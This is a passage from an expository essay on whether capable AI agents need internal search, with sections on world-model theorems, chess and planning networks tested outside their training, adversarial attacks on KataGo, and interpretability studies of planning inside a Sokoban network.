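Vendrov used "search" to mean evaluating many candidates before returning the best one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth answered that this is only the crudest way to search. He defines general-purpose search only by what it does, which is to turn goals into plans. Good versions spend little time on complete candidates and mostly work on smaller parts of the problem and on the constraints that any solution must satisfy.

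Wentworth expects a search process that accepts many goals to be useful even to a system with only one final goal, because the system can reuse it for every intermediate goal. Suppose a route passes 20 junctions with two choices at each, which gives 1,048,576 possible routes. A traveler who knows that every sensible route crosses the same bridge halfway can plan the two halves separately, comparing only 1,024 options for each, or 2,048 in total. The traveler uses the same method for both halves, with a different destination each time.

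He adds that good heuristics usually depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, the bridge matters to anyone who has to cross the river, whatever they plan to do on the other side. A planner can also generate heuristics by dropping some constraints, solving the easier problem, and using that solution to guide its work on the full problem. A system that faces many goals would therefore need fewer separate parts with a general planner and shared knowledge of its environment than with a special rule for every goal.

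Vendrov agreed that people solve problems in roughly this way but called it "not very search-like" because they directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. Another participant complained that Wentworth's definition seemed to cover every way of solving a problem, including looking up the answer in a table. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

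His reply weakens the objection that search takes too much computation, but it also makes the original conclusion less informative. If any process that turns many kinds of goals into plans counts as search, then a system that succeeds at many kinds of goals searches almost by definition. Researchers would still have to find out how the process works. The definition does suggest one real test. If someone replaced only the goal inside such a system, the system should pursue the new goal competently. A collection of habits that each served the old goal in its own way would fail this test. Researchers may have trouble finding the goal, though. *Searching for Search* warns that a network might compare things such as threats on a chessboard, which look nothing like complete plans.

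### Whether heuristics are enough

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network without an added search program could play chess well only if it learned something like a search of its own. The critic who had objected to their assumption about $f$ disagreed, arguing that with enough computing, training could produce a very large collection of heuristics that played well, and that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. The critic agreed that adding a search program would improve such a system further. One of the authors replied that this was a matter of degree, with heuristics doing fairly well, some search doing better, and more search doing better still. These positions are compatible because search could improve a given set of heuristics even if heuristics alone could reach any level of performance with unlimited training.

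Another participant offered a game as a counterexample. It uses SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into 256 bits that change unpredictably if the text changes even slightly. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to an initially empty text, and after each turn a program replaces the text with its hash. The first player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. A computer can check all 1,024 sequences of moves in an instant, but a rule of thumb can't help a player choose a move, because a nearly winning position looks like any other.

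In this form, a player could memorize the answers, because whichever player can force a win needs to know the right move in at most 62 positions. The participant also suggested a one-player version that begins with a random text. Memorizing doesn't help there because the same text almost never comes up twice. A player who can compute the scrambling will find a winning sequence after about two tries on average, while everyone else wins half the time.

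The critic replied that the claim covered only realistic tasks, but admitted not yet knowing how to define them. That makes the claim hard to test, since anyone can dismiss a counterexample as unrealistic. The game does prove that heuristics fail when nothing from past experience carries over, but it also gives the searching player exact knowledge of the rules. Most new conditions in the real world are less extreme. They have some regularities that heuristics can use, and planners have imperfect information about them.

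The critic also raised that last problem. Search works well in new conditions only if the system can correctly identify its options, predict their results and judge those results. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, gets the rules of each game from its programmers, so it can predict perfectly which position each move leads to. The developers of the best programs for the video games Dota and StarCraft had no perfect simulator like this and did not use AlphaZero's approach.

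When a planner's predictions are imperfect, more search can make it overestimate its chosen plan by more. Suppose it compares 100 equally good plans, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. It will choose the plan it overestimates most, on average by about 25 points. With 10,000 plans, that rises to about 39 points. In familiar conditions, the planner may have learned to predict well enough for this not to matter, but it has had less chance to learn in new ones.

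Search and heuristics also influence each other over time. A parent in the same discussion described a child who began each new logic puzzle with trial and error, gradually came to see solutions at a glance, and went back to trial and error when the puzzles changed. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* uses the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a long search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. According to the essay, neural networks probably contain a similar mix of many heuristics and some search-like abilities, rather than a tidy planning program. If so, observers may not find a clear line between systems that search and systems that don't.

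### Proofs about changed causes and effects

The arguments so far are about what training tends to produce, which is uncertain. Mathematicians can avoid that uncertainty by assuming that a system is competent and proving what information it must contain. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby tried this in 1970 with a theorem usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." But their definition of a model is so loose that it can include a rule of taking the same action in every state.

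Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a more demanding result. They describe an environment as a set of variables that influence one another, such as exposure to a germ, infection and fever. An agent, which here means anything that makes decisions, observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score. Its decision does not change the variables, just as a doctor's diagnosis does not change whether the patient has an infection. Someone then alters the environment by setting a variable to a certain value, by transforming it according to a fixed rule, or by choosing among such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent is told exactly what the change was but gets no chance to practice.

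If the agent makes the best possible decision after every change of this kind, then in almost all such environments an outsider can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal links among all the variables that affect the score, including ones the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions are only close to the best, the reconstruction is approximate and may leave out weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall as long as the shortfall is small.

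Decisions can reveal causes. For example, a doctor scores a point for each patient correctly labeled as infected or not infected. Exposure to a germ causes infection 80 percent of the time. In a new ward, a share $r$ of the patients have been exposed and the rest have been made immune, but the doctor isn't told which are which. Each patient's chance of infection is then $0.8r$, and an ideal doctor who knows $r$ starts labeling everyone as infected once $r$ passes 0.625, where that chance reaches 0.5. An outsider who sees the switch can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80 percent.

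The theorem concerns changed causes and effects, but it assumes the agent is told what changed. Burke and Wills and the Norse farmers had to discover what was different, and they failed. Richens and Everitt reply that any knowledge an agent needs when it is told about a change, it also needs when it isn't told. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how the agent discovers the change. The theorem also applies only to agents that succeed after every possible change to every variable, which is far more than any farmer or AI system has demonstrated. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need to know much less.

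### Proofs about changed goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers changes in goals. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where every state is reachable from every other and the effects of actions never change. The agent sees the current state and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice among several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

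Let $p$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues showed how to calculate an estimate $\hat p$ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when $n$ is 10, 0.075 when $n$ is 100, and 0.024 when $n$ is 1,000. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its world. This does not hold for agents that are only good at reaching a goal in the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices by such an agent can reveal nothing about these probabilities.

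The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70 percent of the time. Its goal is to make 100 attempts and have the door open at most $k$ times if its first action is "left", or more than $k$ times if its first action is "right". An ideal agent chooses "right" when $k$ is 69 or less and "left" when $k$ is 70 or more. An outsider who tests every value of $k$ can infer the 70 percent from the point where the choice changes.

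The theorem leaves an important gap for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 1 percent, the formula with an $n$ of 100 and a $\delta$ of 0.1 allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent may act as if the outcome were impossible. A system could meet the theorem's standard and still be unprepared for the kind of rare change that wiped out the simulated populations of copiers.

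Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to succeed only at goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than the original theorem assumed. Random choices make the outsider's estimate less accurate, but the agent still has to learn about its world.

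*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent succeed at every goal with a requirement that it succeed on average. The proof depends on how much an agent loses by betting wrongly. Suppose one bet wins 80 percent of the time and the alternative wins 20 percent, and the agent's success rate is within 5 percent of the best possible. It can then choose the worse bet no more than about 7 percent of the time. But if the bets win 51 and 49 percent of the time, an agent that always chooses the worse one loses only about 4 percent, so it can stay within the limit without knowing which bet is better. Success on average therefore requires that knowledge only in tasks where choosing the worse bet would lower the agent's success rate substantially.

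Nayebi also considered agents with a partial view of their environment. Different hidden causes can then produce the same observations, so an outsider may be unable to recover the true probabilities. The agent must still remember enough to tell apart histories that call for clearly different bets. For example, two commuters may wait at the same crossroads, but the one who heard on the radio that the bridge had closed should turn toward the tunnel.

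### Why a world model is not yet search

None of these agents has to search to meet the conditions of the theorems. The doctor could follow the rule "label everyone as infected if more than 62.5 percent were exposed", and the robot could follow the rule "go left if $k$ is at least 70 percent of the attempts". Each rule is a heuristic that contains an accurate fact about the world. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, and do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. Cifuentes adds that the goals in the proof mostly test whether an agent can judge which of two events is more likely, rather than whether it moves through its environment intelligently.

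A defender of search could answer that such rules only work for the simple bets in the proofs. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their permitted length $n$, roughly as $2^{2^n}$. That is about 4 billion goals when $n$ is 5, and a number with more than 300 digits when $n$ is 10. No network could store a separate response to each. A network that succeeds at all of them must work out its response from the goal and what it knows, which is general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense.

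This is a good argument against a giant table of answers, but it doesn't establish that the network compares plans. For example, a learner with a successor representation can adapt to some new goals without exploring any routes. The theorems can't distinguish between such methods because they put no limit on computation and concern only the agent's behavior. They also treat the agent as a single unit, so a network that passes every goal to a separate route planner can satisfy them even if the only accurate model of the world is the planner's map.

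## Tests of game-playing and planning networks outside their training

With computer programs, researchers can run the comparison that the historical cases lacked. They can train a network, freeze it, and compare how well it handles unfamiliar problems when it acts on its first output and when a search program uses it to look ahead before acting. Both versions have the same learned knowledge, so any difference in their results comes from the search. Some studies instead compare a network with a separate search engine, which is a less controlled test because the two also contain different knowledge.

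### A chess network that imitates a search engine

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish. The training data paired about 528 million positions from online games with the move that Stockfish scored highest in each. The network takes a description of the current position and assigns a probability to every move. It has no search program and no filter to block illegal moves.

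Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same color. Such positions arise only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and turns into another piece. The team then tested the network on the removed positions. They also tested it on the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces within certain limits, and on shuffles that break those limits. Their strangest boards had up to 15 white knights and four white rooks.

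| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-color bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
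| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over to new positions better than its ability to choose good ones. Its only illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their own king, and it made this mistake in 4 of 342 cases.

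Move quality is harder to compare across the rows because a puzzle usually has one clearly best move, while an opening has several good ones. A shuffled starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and both Stockfish and the network ignored the eight that advance a pawn by one square. A random pick from the other 12 would match Stockfish's first choice 8 percent of the time and be among its top three 25 percent of the time. The network's rates were 23 and 52 percent, well above chance but far below its usual rates. On the crowded boards, White is so far ahead that many moves may be about equally good, which probably explains part of the low agreement.

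Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish (levels 0 to 4 out of 20). Each pair of players met 100 times. In Horde, the third game they used, White starts with 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The ratings below are relative, with an average of zero in each tournament.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
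|---|---|---|---|
| Network's place among six players | Third | Fifth | Last |
| Network's rating | 88 | −110 | −350 |
| Level 2 engine's rating | −27 | 14 | 10 |
| Level 0 engine's rating | −253 | −227 | −223 |

The network was 115 points ahead of the level 2 engine in standard chess and 124 points behind it in Chess960. This fits the claim that search helps in new situations, because the engines could work out each shuffled position afresh. But the network's standing fell much less against human players on Lichess, an online chess site, where it ranked above 48.5 percent of players in standard chess and 42.9 percent in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, which help less when the pieces are shuffled.

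The network's skill originally came from search. Stockfish spent about 1.5 seconds on each training position, or some 25 years of computing time in total, and training compressed the results into the network. Its success can therefore show only that a system doesn't always have to search when it acts, not that competence arises without search.

Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde at all, because its goal is to checkmate a king and White doesn't have one. For the Horde tournament, Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version whose programmers had built in the rules and goals of many variants. The search engine adapted to the new goal only because people supplied it. The network wasn't given the goal, since its input describes the pieces on the board but not which game is being played.

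The network still won some games in Horde, including 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper also reports 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows White winning 205 of those 250 games with no draws, which leaves 45 wins for Black. Perhaps 76 is the total for both colors, since it is the sum of 31 and 45. The wins as Black are less surprising because capturing pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess and also serves Black's goal in Horde.

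### Adding search to the same network

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) tests a chess network with and without one step of lookahead, the smallest possible amount of search. Playing the move it ranked highest, the network reached a rating of 2347 and solved 93.5 percent of a set of puzzles. Evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the best raised these figures to 2385 and 97.6 percent but took about 20 times as much computation. The test used ordinary chess positions, so it measures what lookahead adds in familiar conditions.

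Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied a more complicated system, DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a world model and uses it to search through imagined futures. MuZero can use this search to find better moves for the network to learn, to choose its actions during training, and to choose its actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, video games and simulated robots. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

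| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, only one step of lookahead in training | 46.7 |
| To work out what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and also to choose actions after training | 100 |

Search during training added about 44 points, and search after training added about 10. Search after training helped mainly in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging a simulated double pendulum upright. In the other tasks, the network could mostly rely on what it had learned from search during training.

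Those results all came from familiar conditions. To test new ones, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, then tested them in mazes of a different design. Searching up to 125 imagined futures per move helped slightly, but with more search, scores fell sharply because errors in the learned world model added up over longer plans. Replacing the learned model with the game's exact rules helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores leveled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

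Another test by Hamrick and colleagues shows why an accurate world model isn't enough. MuZero normally spends most of its search on actions the network already favors. When they made it explore all actions evenly, its scores fell sharply, even when it had the exact rules. The network had rarely taken the other actions, so its estimates of where they led were poor, and searching evenly made those estimates more likely to determine which action it chose.

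The paper describes the result as a puzzle. Search does badly in difficult tasks if the network's judgment doesn't carry over to new conditions, and may be unnecessary if it does. But there is a wide range between these extremes, where a network may judge well enough to guide a search in roughly the right direction but make too many mistakes to succeed by itself.

Planning puzzles provide examples of this middle ground. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained networks to score the available actions for a given situation and goal. They tested each network in two ways. In the first, the network took the highest-scoring action at every step, which is model-free choice. In the second, a search program used the scores to decide which sequences of actions to explore.

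The test problems came from a 2023 planning competition and were far larger than the training problems. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, the networks trained with at most 29 blocks and were tested with up to 488. The table shows the share of 90 test problems solved in six of the ten problem types, with search limited to exploring 10,000 options or running for an hour.

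| Problem type | Highest score at each step | Same scores with search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 100% | 27% |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 73% | 57% |
| Satellite (scheduling observations) | 61% | 33% |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% |

Search lowered the success rate in eight of the ten problem types, and Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons. First, some problems have so many possible actions, more than 46 million at the start of the most extreme one, that the search ran out of budget. Second, the scores were better for ranking the actions available at one moment than for comparing situations in different parts of a long plan. Search requires both kinds of comparison, while choosing the best next step requires only the first.

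The result reversed with smaller problems and a budget of 100,000. On 1,000 Sokoban puzzles of a fixed size, the network solved 681 without search and all 1,000 with it. In PushWorld, a related puzzle with irregularly shaped blocks, Aichmüller and colleagues trained a network on computer-generated levels and tested it on harder ones designed by people. It solved 5 of 63 without search and 48 with it. A wrong push in these puzzles can make the goal unreachable, so it helps a great deal to discover the mistake before making it.

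LAMA, a planner that searches but has learned nothing, solved 62.5 percent of problems when averaged over the ten types in the competition, and the networks acting without search solved 62 percent. Neither was better on every type, even though the rules of the problems were completely known. LAMA solved every Satellite problem but only a third of the Spanner problems, all of which the networks solved.

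As in the chess study, search helped to produce the networks. Aichmüller and colleagues trained them on the results of searches, and the improving scores made later searches more efficient. A rival method that learned without this kind of search did about as well in Blocksworld and better in Transport, but it solved only 309 of the 1,000 Sokoban puzzles, while the new networks solved 681 by themselves. Search during training seems to matter most in Sokoban, where search while acting also matters most.

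Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, compared five systems that use learning to guide search in BoulderDash, a game in which the player collects diamonds behind locked doors. The training problems required one key, and a later test required two keys to open two doors in a row. The four systems that had learned which actions to favor each solved all 100 test problems. The fifth, which had learned only to estimate the distance to the goal, solved 73.

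The solutions took about 70 steps, and the most efficient system explored only 71 positions on average to find one. Its learned action preferences were therefore right nearly every time, so its search had almost nothing to correct. The system with only distance estimates explored more than 9,700 positions in the problems it solved. Tuero and colleagues suspect that its estimates were poor because it had trained on shorter distances. The test shows that learned habits can extend to a longer chain of familiar steps, but it can't show what search added, because every system used it.

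### KataGo and the ring of stones

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It is programmed with the exact rules, can examine thousands of positions before each move, and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

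The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked when KataGo did little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a second attacker against the version of KataGo protected by the passing rule, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attack also worked against KataGo without the passing rule, as the table shows.

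| Search by KataGo per move | Attacker's wins | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 positions | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows differ by only five games, which could easily be chance, but KataGo clearly did better when it searched a million positions than when it searched a few thousand. It still lost most of its games with about 2,400 times the amount of search that already makes it superhuman. With that much search, each move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

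More search failed to solve the problem because KataGo uses its network to evaluate the positions that the search reaches. The network wrongly rated the ring as safe, so lines of play that lost it were scored as wins until the capture was close. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, then reversed its estimate just before losing the ring, often with one move to go. Wills made a similar mistake with nardoo when he took his satisfied appetite as a sign that the food was nourishing him.

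The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, and looking further ahead didn't improve its results. It won with a special-purpose routine that people can also learn. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start and had spent months studying it.

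In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. This stopped the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker to use a larger ring. The retrained attacker won 56 percent of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

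The second repair alternated between improving the attacker and improving the defense, nine times each. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, not used in those rounds, won 81 percent when the defender examined 512 positions but only 4 percent at 4,096. Search was therefore a better defense against this attacker once training had improved the network's judgment.

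The third repair used a different type of network. Earlier Go programs used networks that process the board in small neighboring patches, which might explain why they misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it reached the level of top human players. An attacker still beat it with rings 78 percent of the time, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. They now suspect that the weakness comes from the training process, in which a program plays only against itself and may never meet an opponent who would expose its mistakes.

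KataGo's defeats are the strongest evidence against the idea that search is enough for competence in unfamiliar situations. The rules and goal of the game hadn't changed, and KataGo had a perfect model of how each move changes the board. But Wang and colleagues looked for a type of position it handled badly, so we can infer little from the results about how often it would fail in unfamiliar positions that weren't chosen to exploit it. The results also don't show that search is unnecessary, because KataGo did even worse without it.

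Tseng and colleagues point out that a person who understands the attack can easily tell a beginner how to defend against it. KataGo's network, by contrast, was frozen during play, so it could lose to the same attack repeatedly without learning anything. It had no way to correct its judgment, much as a population of copiers with no individual learners has no way to correct its routines.

### Training on millions of tasks

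If broad heuristics are enough, a system trained on a sufficiently wide range of tasks should do well on new ones without an added search program. In 2021 DeepMind described agents trained on a wide range of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the terrain, objects, goals and other players. A goal might be to bring a purple sphere close to a yellow pyramid, or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The last generation of agents was trained on about 3.4 million different tasks in 4,000 worlds.

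The agents received a description of the goal as input and acted on a network's output, with no program to search through plans. The researchers tested them on tasks held back from training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents scored at least some reward on every computer-generated test task that a person could solve. That breadth is impressive, but an agent can score some reward and still play badly.

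When the agents met an unfamiliar task, they often moved objects around until the goal was met, and then stopped changing things. DeepMind's researchers called this a heuristic behavior. It works in many situations, provided that mistakes are harmless and the agent can recognize success. It would often fail in Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

A second DeepMind project, published in 2023, made the tasks harder by hiding some of the rules. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent had to discover which objects did this. It got several attempts at each new task and could remember earlier attempts, but its network's weights did not change. On unfamiliar tasks, the agent improved over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. Agents trained on larger and more varied sets of tasks adapted better.

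This is the best evidence for breadth, because the agent had to find out what its actions did before it could use them. Training had given it a general routine for exploring, remembering and exploiting what it found. However, the unfamiliar tasks were new combinations of the kinds of objects and rules used in training. The network might also have learned to compare plans internally, and its behavior alone can't rule that out.

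SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in November 2025, follows instructions in video games that were not part of its training. It is built on Gemini, a language model that can reason in written steps, so its success could come from broad training, from searching through options in its written reasoning, or from both.

Simply adding tasks may also leave important gaps. KataGo played an enormous number of training games without learning to judge large rings, because all those games were against itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes methods for finding such gaps. One method, MAESTRO, chooses the environment and the opponent together so that training concentrates on combinations the agent finds difficult. This is also a form of search during training, but for useful problems instead of good actions.

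### How the results differ by kind of novelty

Most of these tests used new situations under the old rules. The table also includes the few that changed causes and effects or goals.

| Kind of novelty | Tests | Results without added search | What search added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situations, old rules | Unfamiliar chess positions, mazes, larger planning problems, rings in Go | Very good in some planning problems, poor in others | A lot in Sokoban, little in new mazes, a loss in many very large problems |
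| Changed causes and effects | Hidden rules in XLand, removed actions in card games | Agents adapted to hidden rules after a few attempts but coped badly with removed actions | No direct comparison |
| Changed goals | Playing Black in Horde, new goals in planning problems and XLand | Poor when the network was not given the goal, often good when it was | Engines played well after programmers supplied the goal |

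In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the actions available to card-playing agents that had learned by playing against themselves. Targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a small poker game and 4.8 times as much in a much larger one. The agents did not recover with further training. But even a perfect planner earns less when an opponent takes away its best options, so these losses don't measure a failure to adapt. A fair test would compare the agents with a player that searched through the remaining actions.

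The XLand agent could discover the hidden rules because it had several attempts at each task. Hamrick's agents and KataGo had no such opportunity, so we can't judge from their results how well search would work when combined with learning about a changed world.

The planning networks handled, without search, goals that were not in their training, which partly undermines the expectation that search helps most when goals change. They could do this because the goal was part of their input and they had trained on many other goals. The chess network did not receive the goal as input when it played Horde, and it had not trained on other goals.

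The planning networks still could not handle goals or rules that used a type of relation between objects absent from their training. They have a separate component for each type of relation, such as one block being on top of another, so they have no trained component for a new type. Aichmüller and colleagues therefore had to leave out five of the harder PushWorld levels. A planner such as LAMA takes the relations from each problem's description and needs no earlier experience with them. In that respect its search is more general than the networks' learned scores, although it still depends on someone writing an accurate description.

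## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

Some networks in the last section did well on unfamiliar problems without an added search program. They may have relied on heuristics or learned during training to search internally. Their moves could look the same either way, so researchers have to examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output.

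### Reading and changing activations

A *linear probe* is a simple formula for predicting one fact from a network's activations. Suppose a network represents one square of a game board with two activations, 3 and 1, and a researcher wants to know whether the box on that square will move left or stay put. The probe has two weights for each answer, one per activation. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and the answer with the higher total is the prediction. With weights of 2 and −1 for "left" and −1 and 2 for "stay", the totals are 5 and −1, so the prediction is "left". The researcher finds the weights by fitting the probe to many examples with known outcomes.

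If the probe is also accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. But the probe might be working out the answer itself, or the network might never use the information. Researchers check the first possibility by fitting the same kind of probe to the raw input or to an untrained network. The probe should be much less accurate there if it depends on what the trained network has computed.

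To test whether the activations guide the network's moves, researchers use an *intervention*, changing the activations and watching what the network does. In the example above, adding the weights for "stay" changes the activations from 3 and 1 to 2 and 3. The totals become 1 and 4, so the probe's output changes to "stay". If the network then leaves the box where it is, the activations were probably guiding its moves.

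### Plans in a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in planner or world model. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its activations over to the next move.

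Bush and colleagues first fitted probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. They did far better than probes that received only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

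The researchers then watched these routes change. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Within a few passes through the layers, the plan switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the network planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that could go to a different target.

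The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of paths to search. If every step has three options, a ten-step search from one end covers $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths, while two five-step searches from opposite ends cover only $2 \times 3^5 = 486$ in total.

When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five moves, giving the network 15 extra passes, its plans came to match its later behavior more closely. Among versions of the network saved at different points in training, those with clearer plans tended to solve more additional levels when given the extra time.

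Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, for the player in half the levels and for a box in the other half. The network normally took the short route. They edited its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point toward the long one. When they edited the player's path, the network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. When they edited a box's path, it used the long route in 56 to 81 percent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in about 28 to 34 percent of cases for the player and 4 to 32 percent for boxes.

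There is strong evidence that the network's plans guide its behavior, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. The evidence for evaluation comes mostly from examples in handmade levels, with no count of how often the network revises its plans. Evidence from the most unfamiliar levels, which had extra boxes or walls that appeared and disappeared during play, is also weaker, because Bush and colleagues show the network forming sensible plans there but do not give a success rate.

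### How the Sokoban network finds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the internals of another network of the same design. For each direction of movement, the network has several grids of activations that match the board. A high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Some weights copy a high value to the next square on the route, which extends the route by one step. These weights represent how a push changes a box's position, so they form part of a world model.

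Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and weaken it until another route can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

Erasing what the 59 grids that held the plan had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 grids cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan grids still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the larger effect did not come only from erasing more grids.

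This network extends several possible routes, drops those that hit obstacles and chooses among the rest, which is a modest form of search. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it a mesa-optimizer, noting that its internal objective differs slightly from the score it was trained on. The score deducts 0.1 for every move, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. Short routes usually win only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

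The network's planning is still far from general-purpose search. New levels put the targets in new places, but the goal is always to get boxes onto targets. That goal is built into the weights that respond to boxes and targets, so the network can't be given a different one, such as lining the boxes up along a wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on larger levels. It had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, including the outer walls. Its last part, which turns the plan into a move, works only at that size, so they replaced it with a small probe. The network's method then carried over to grids with two to three times the area, but it failed on a 16-by-16 level with a long zigzag path. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.2 let the network solve that level and similar ones up to 25 by 25. A factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level, which has 16 times the area of the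 training grids.

The method extends well beyond the training conditions, but its signals seem to become too weak or unstable over long routes. People had to find and correct this problem because the network's weights no longer changed.

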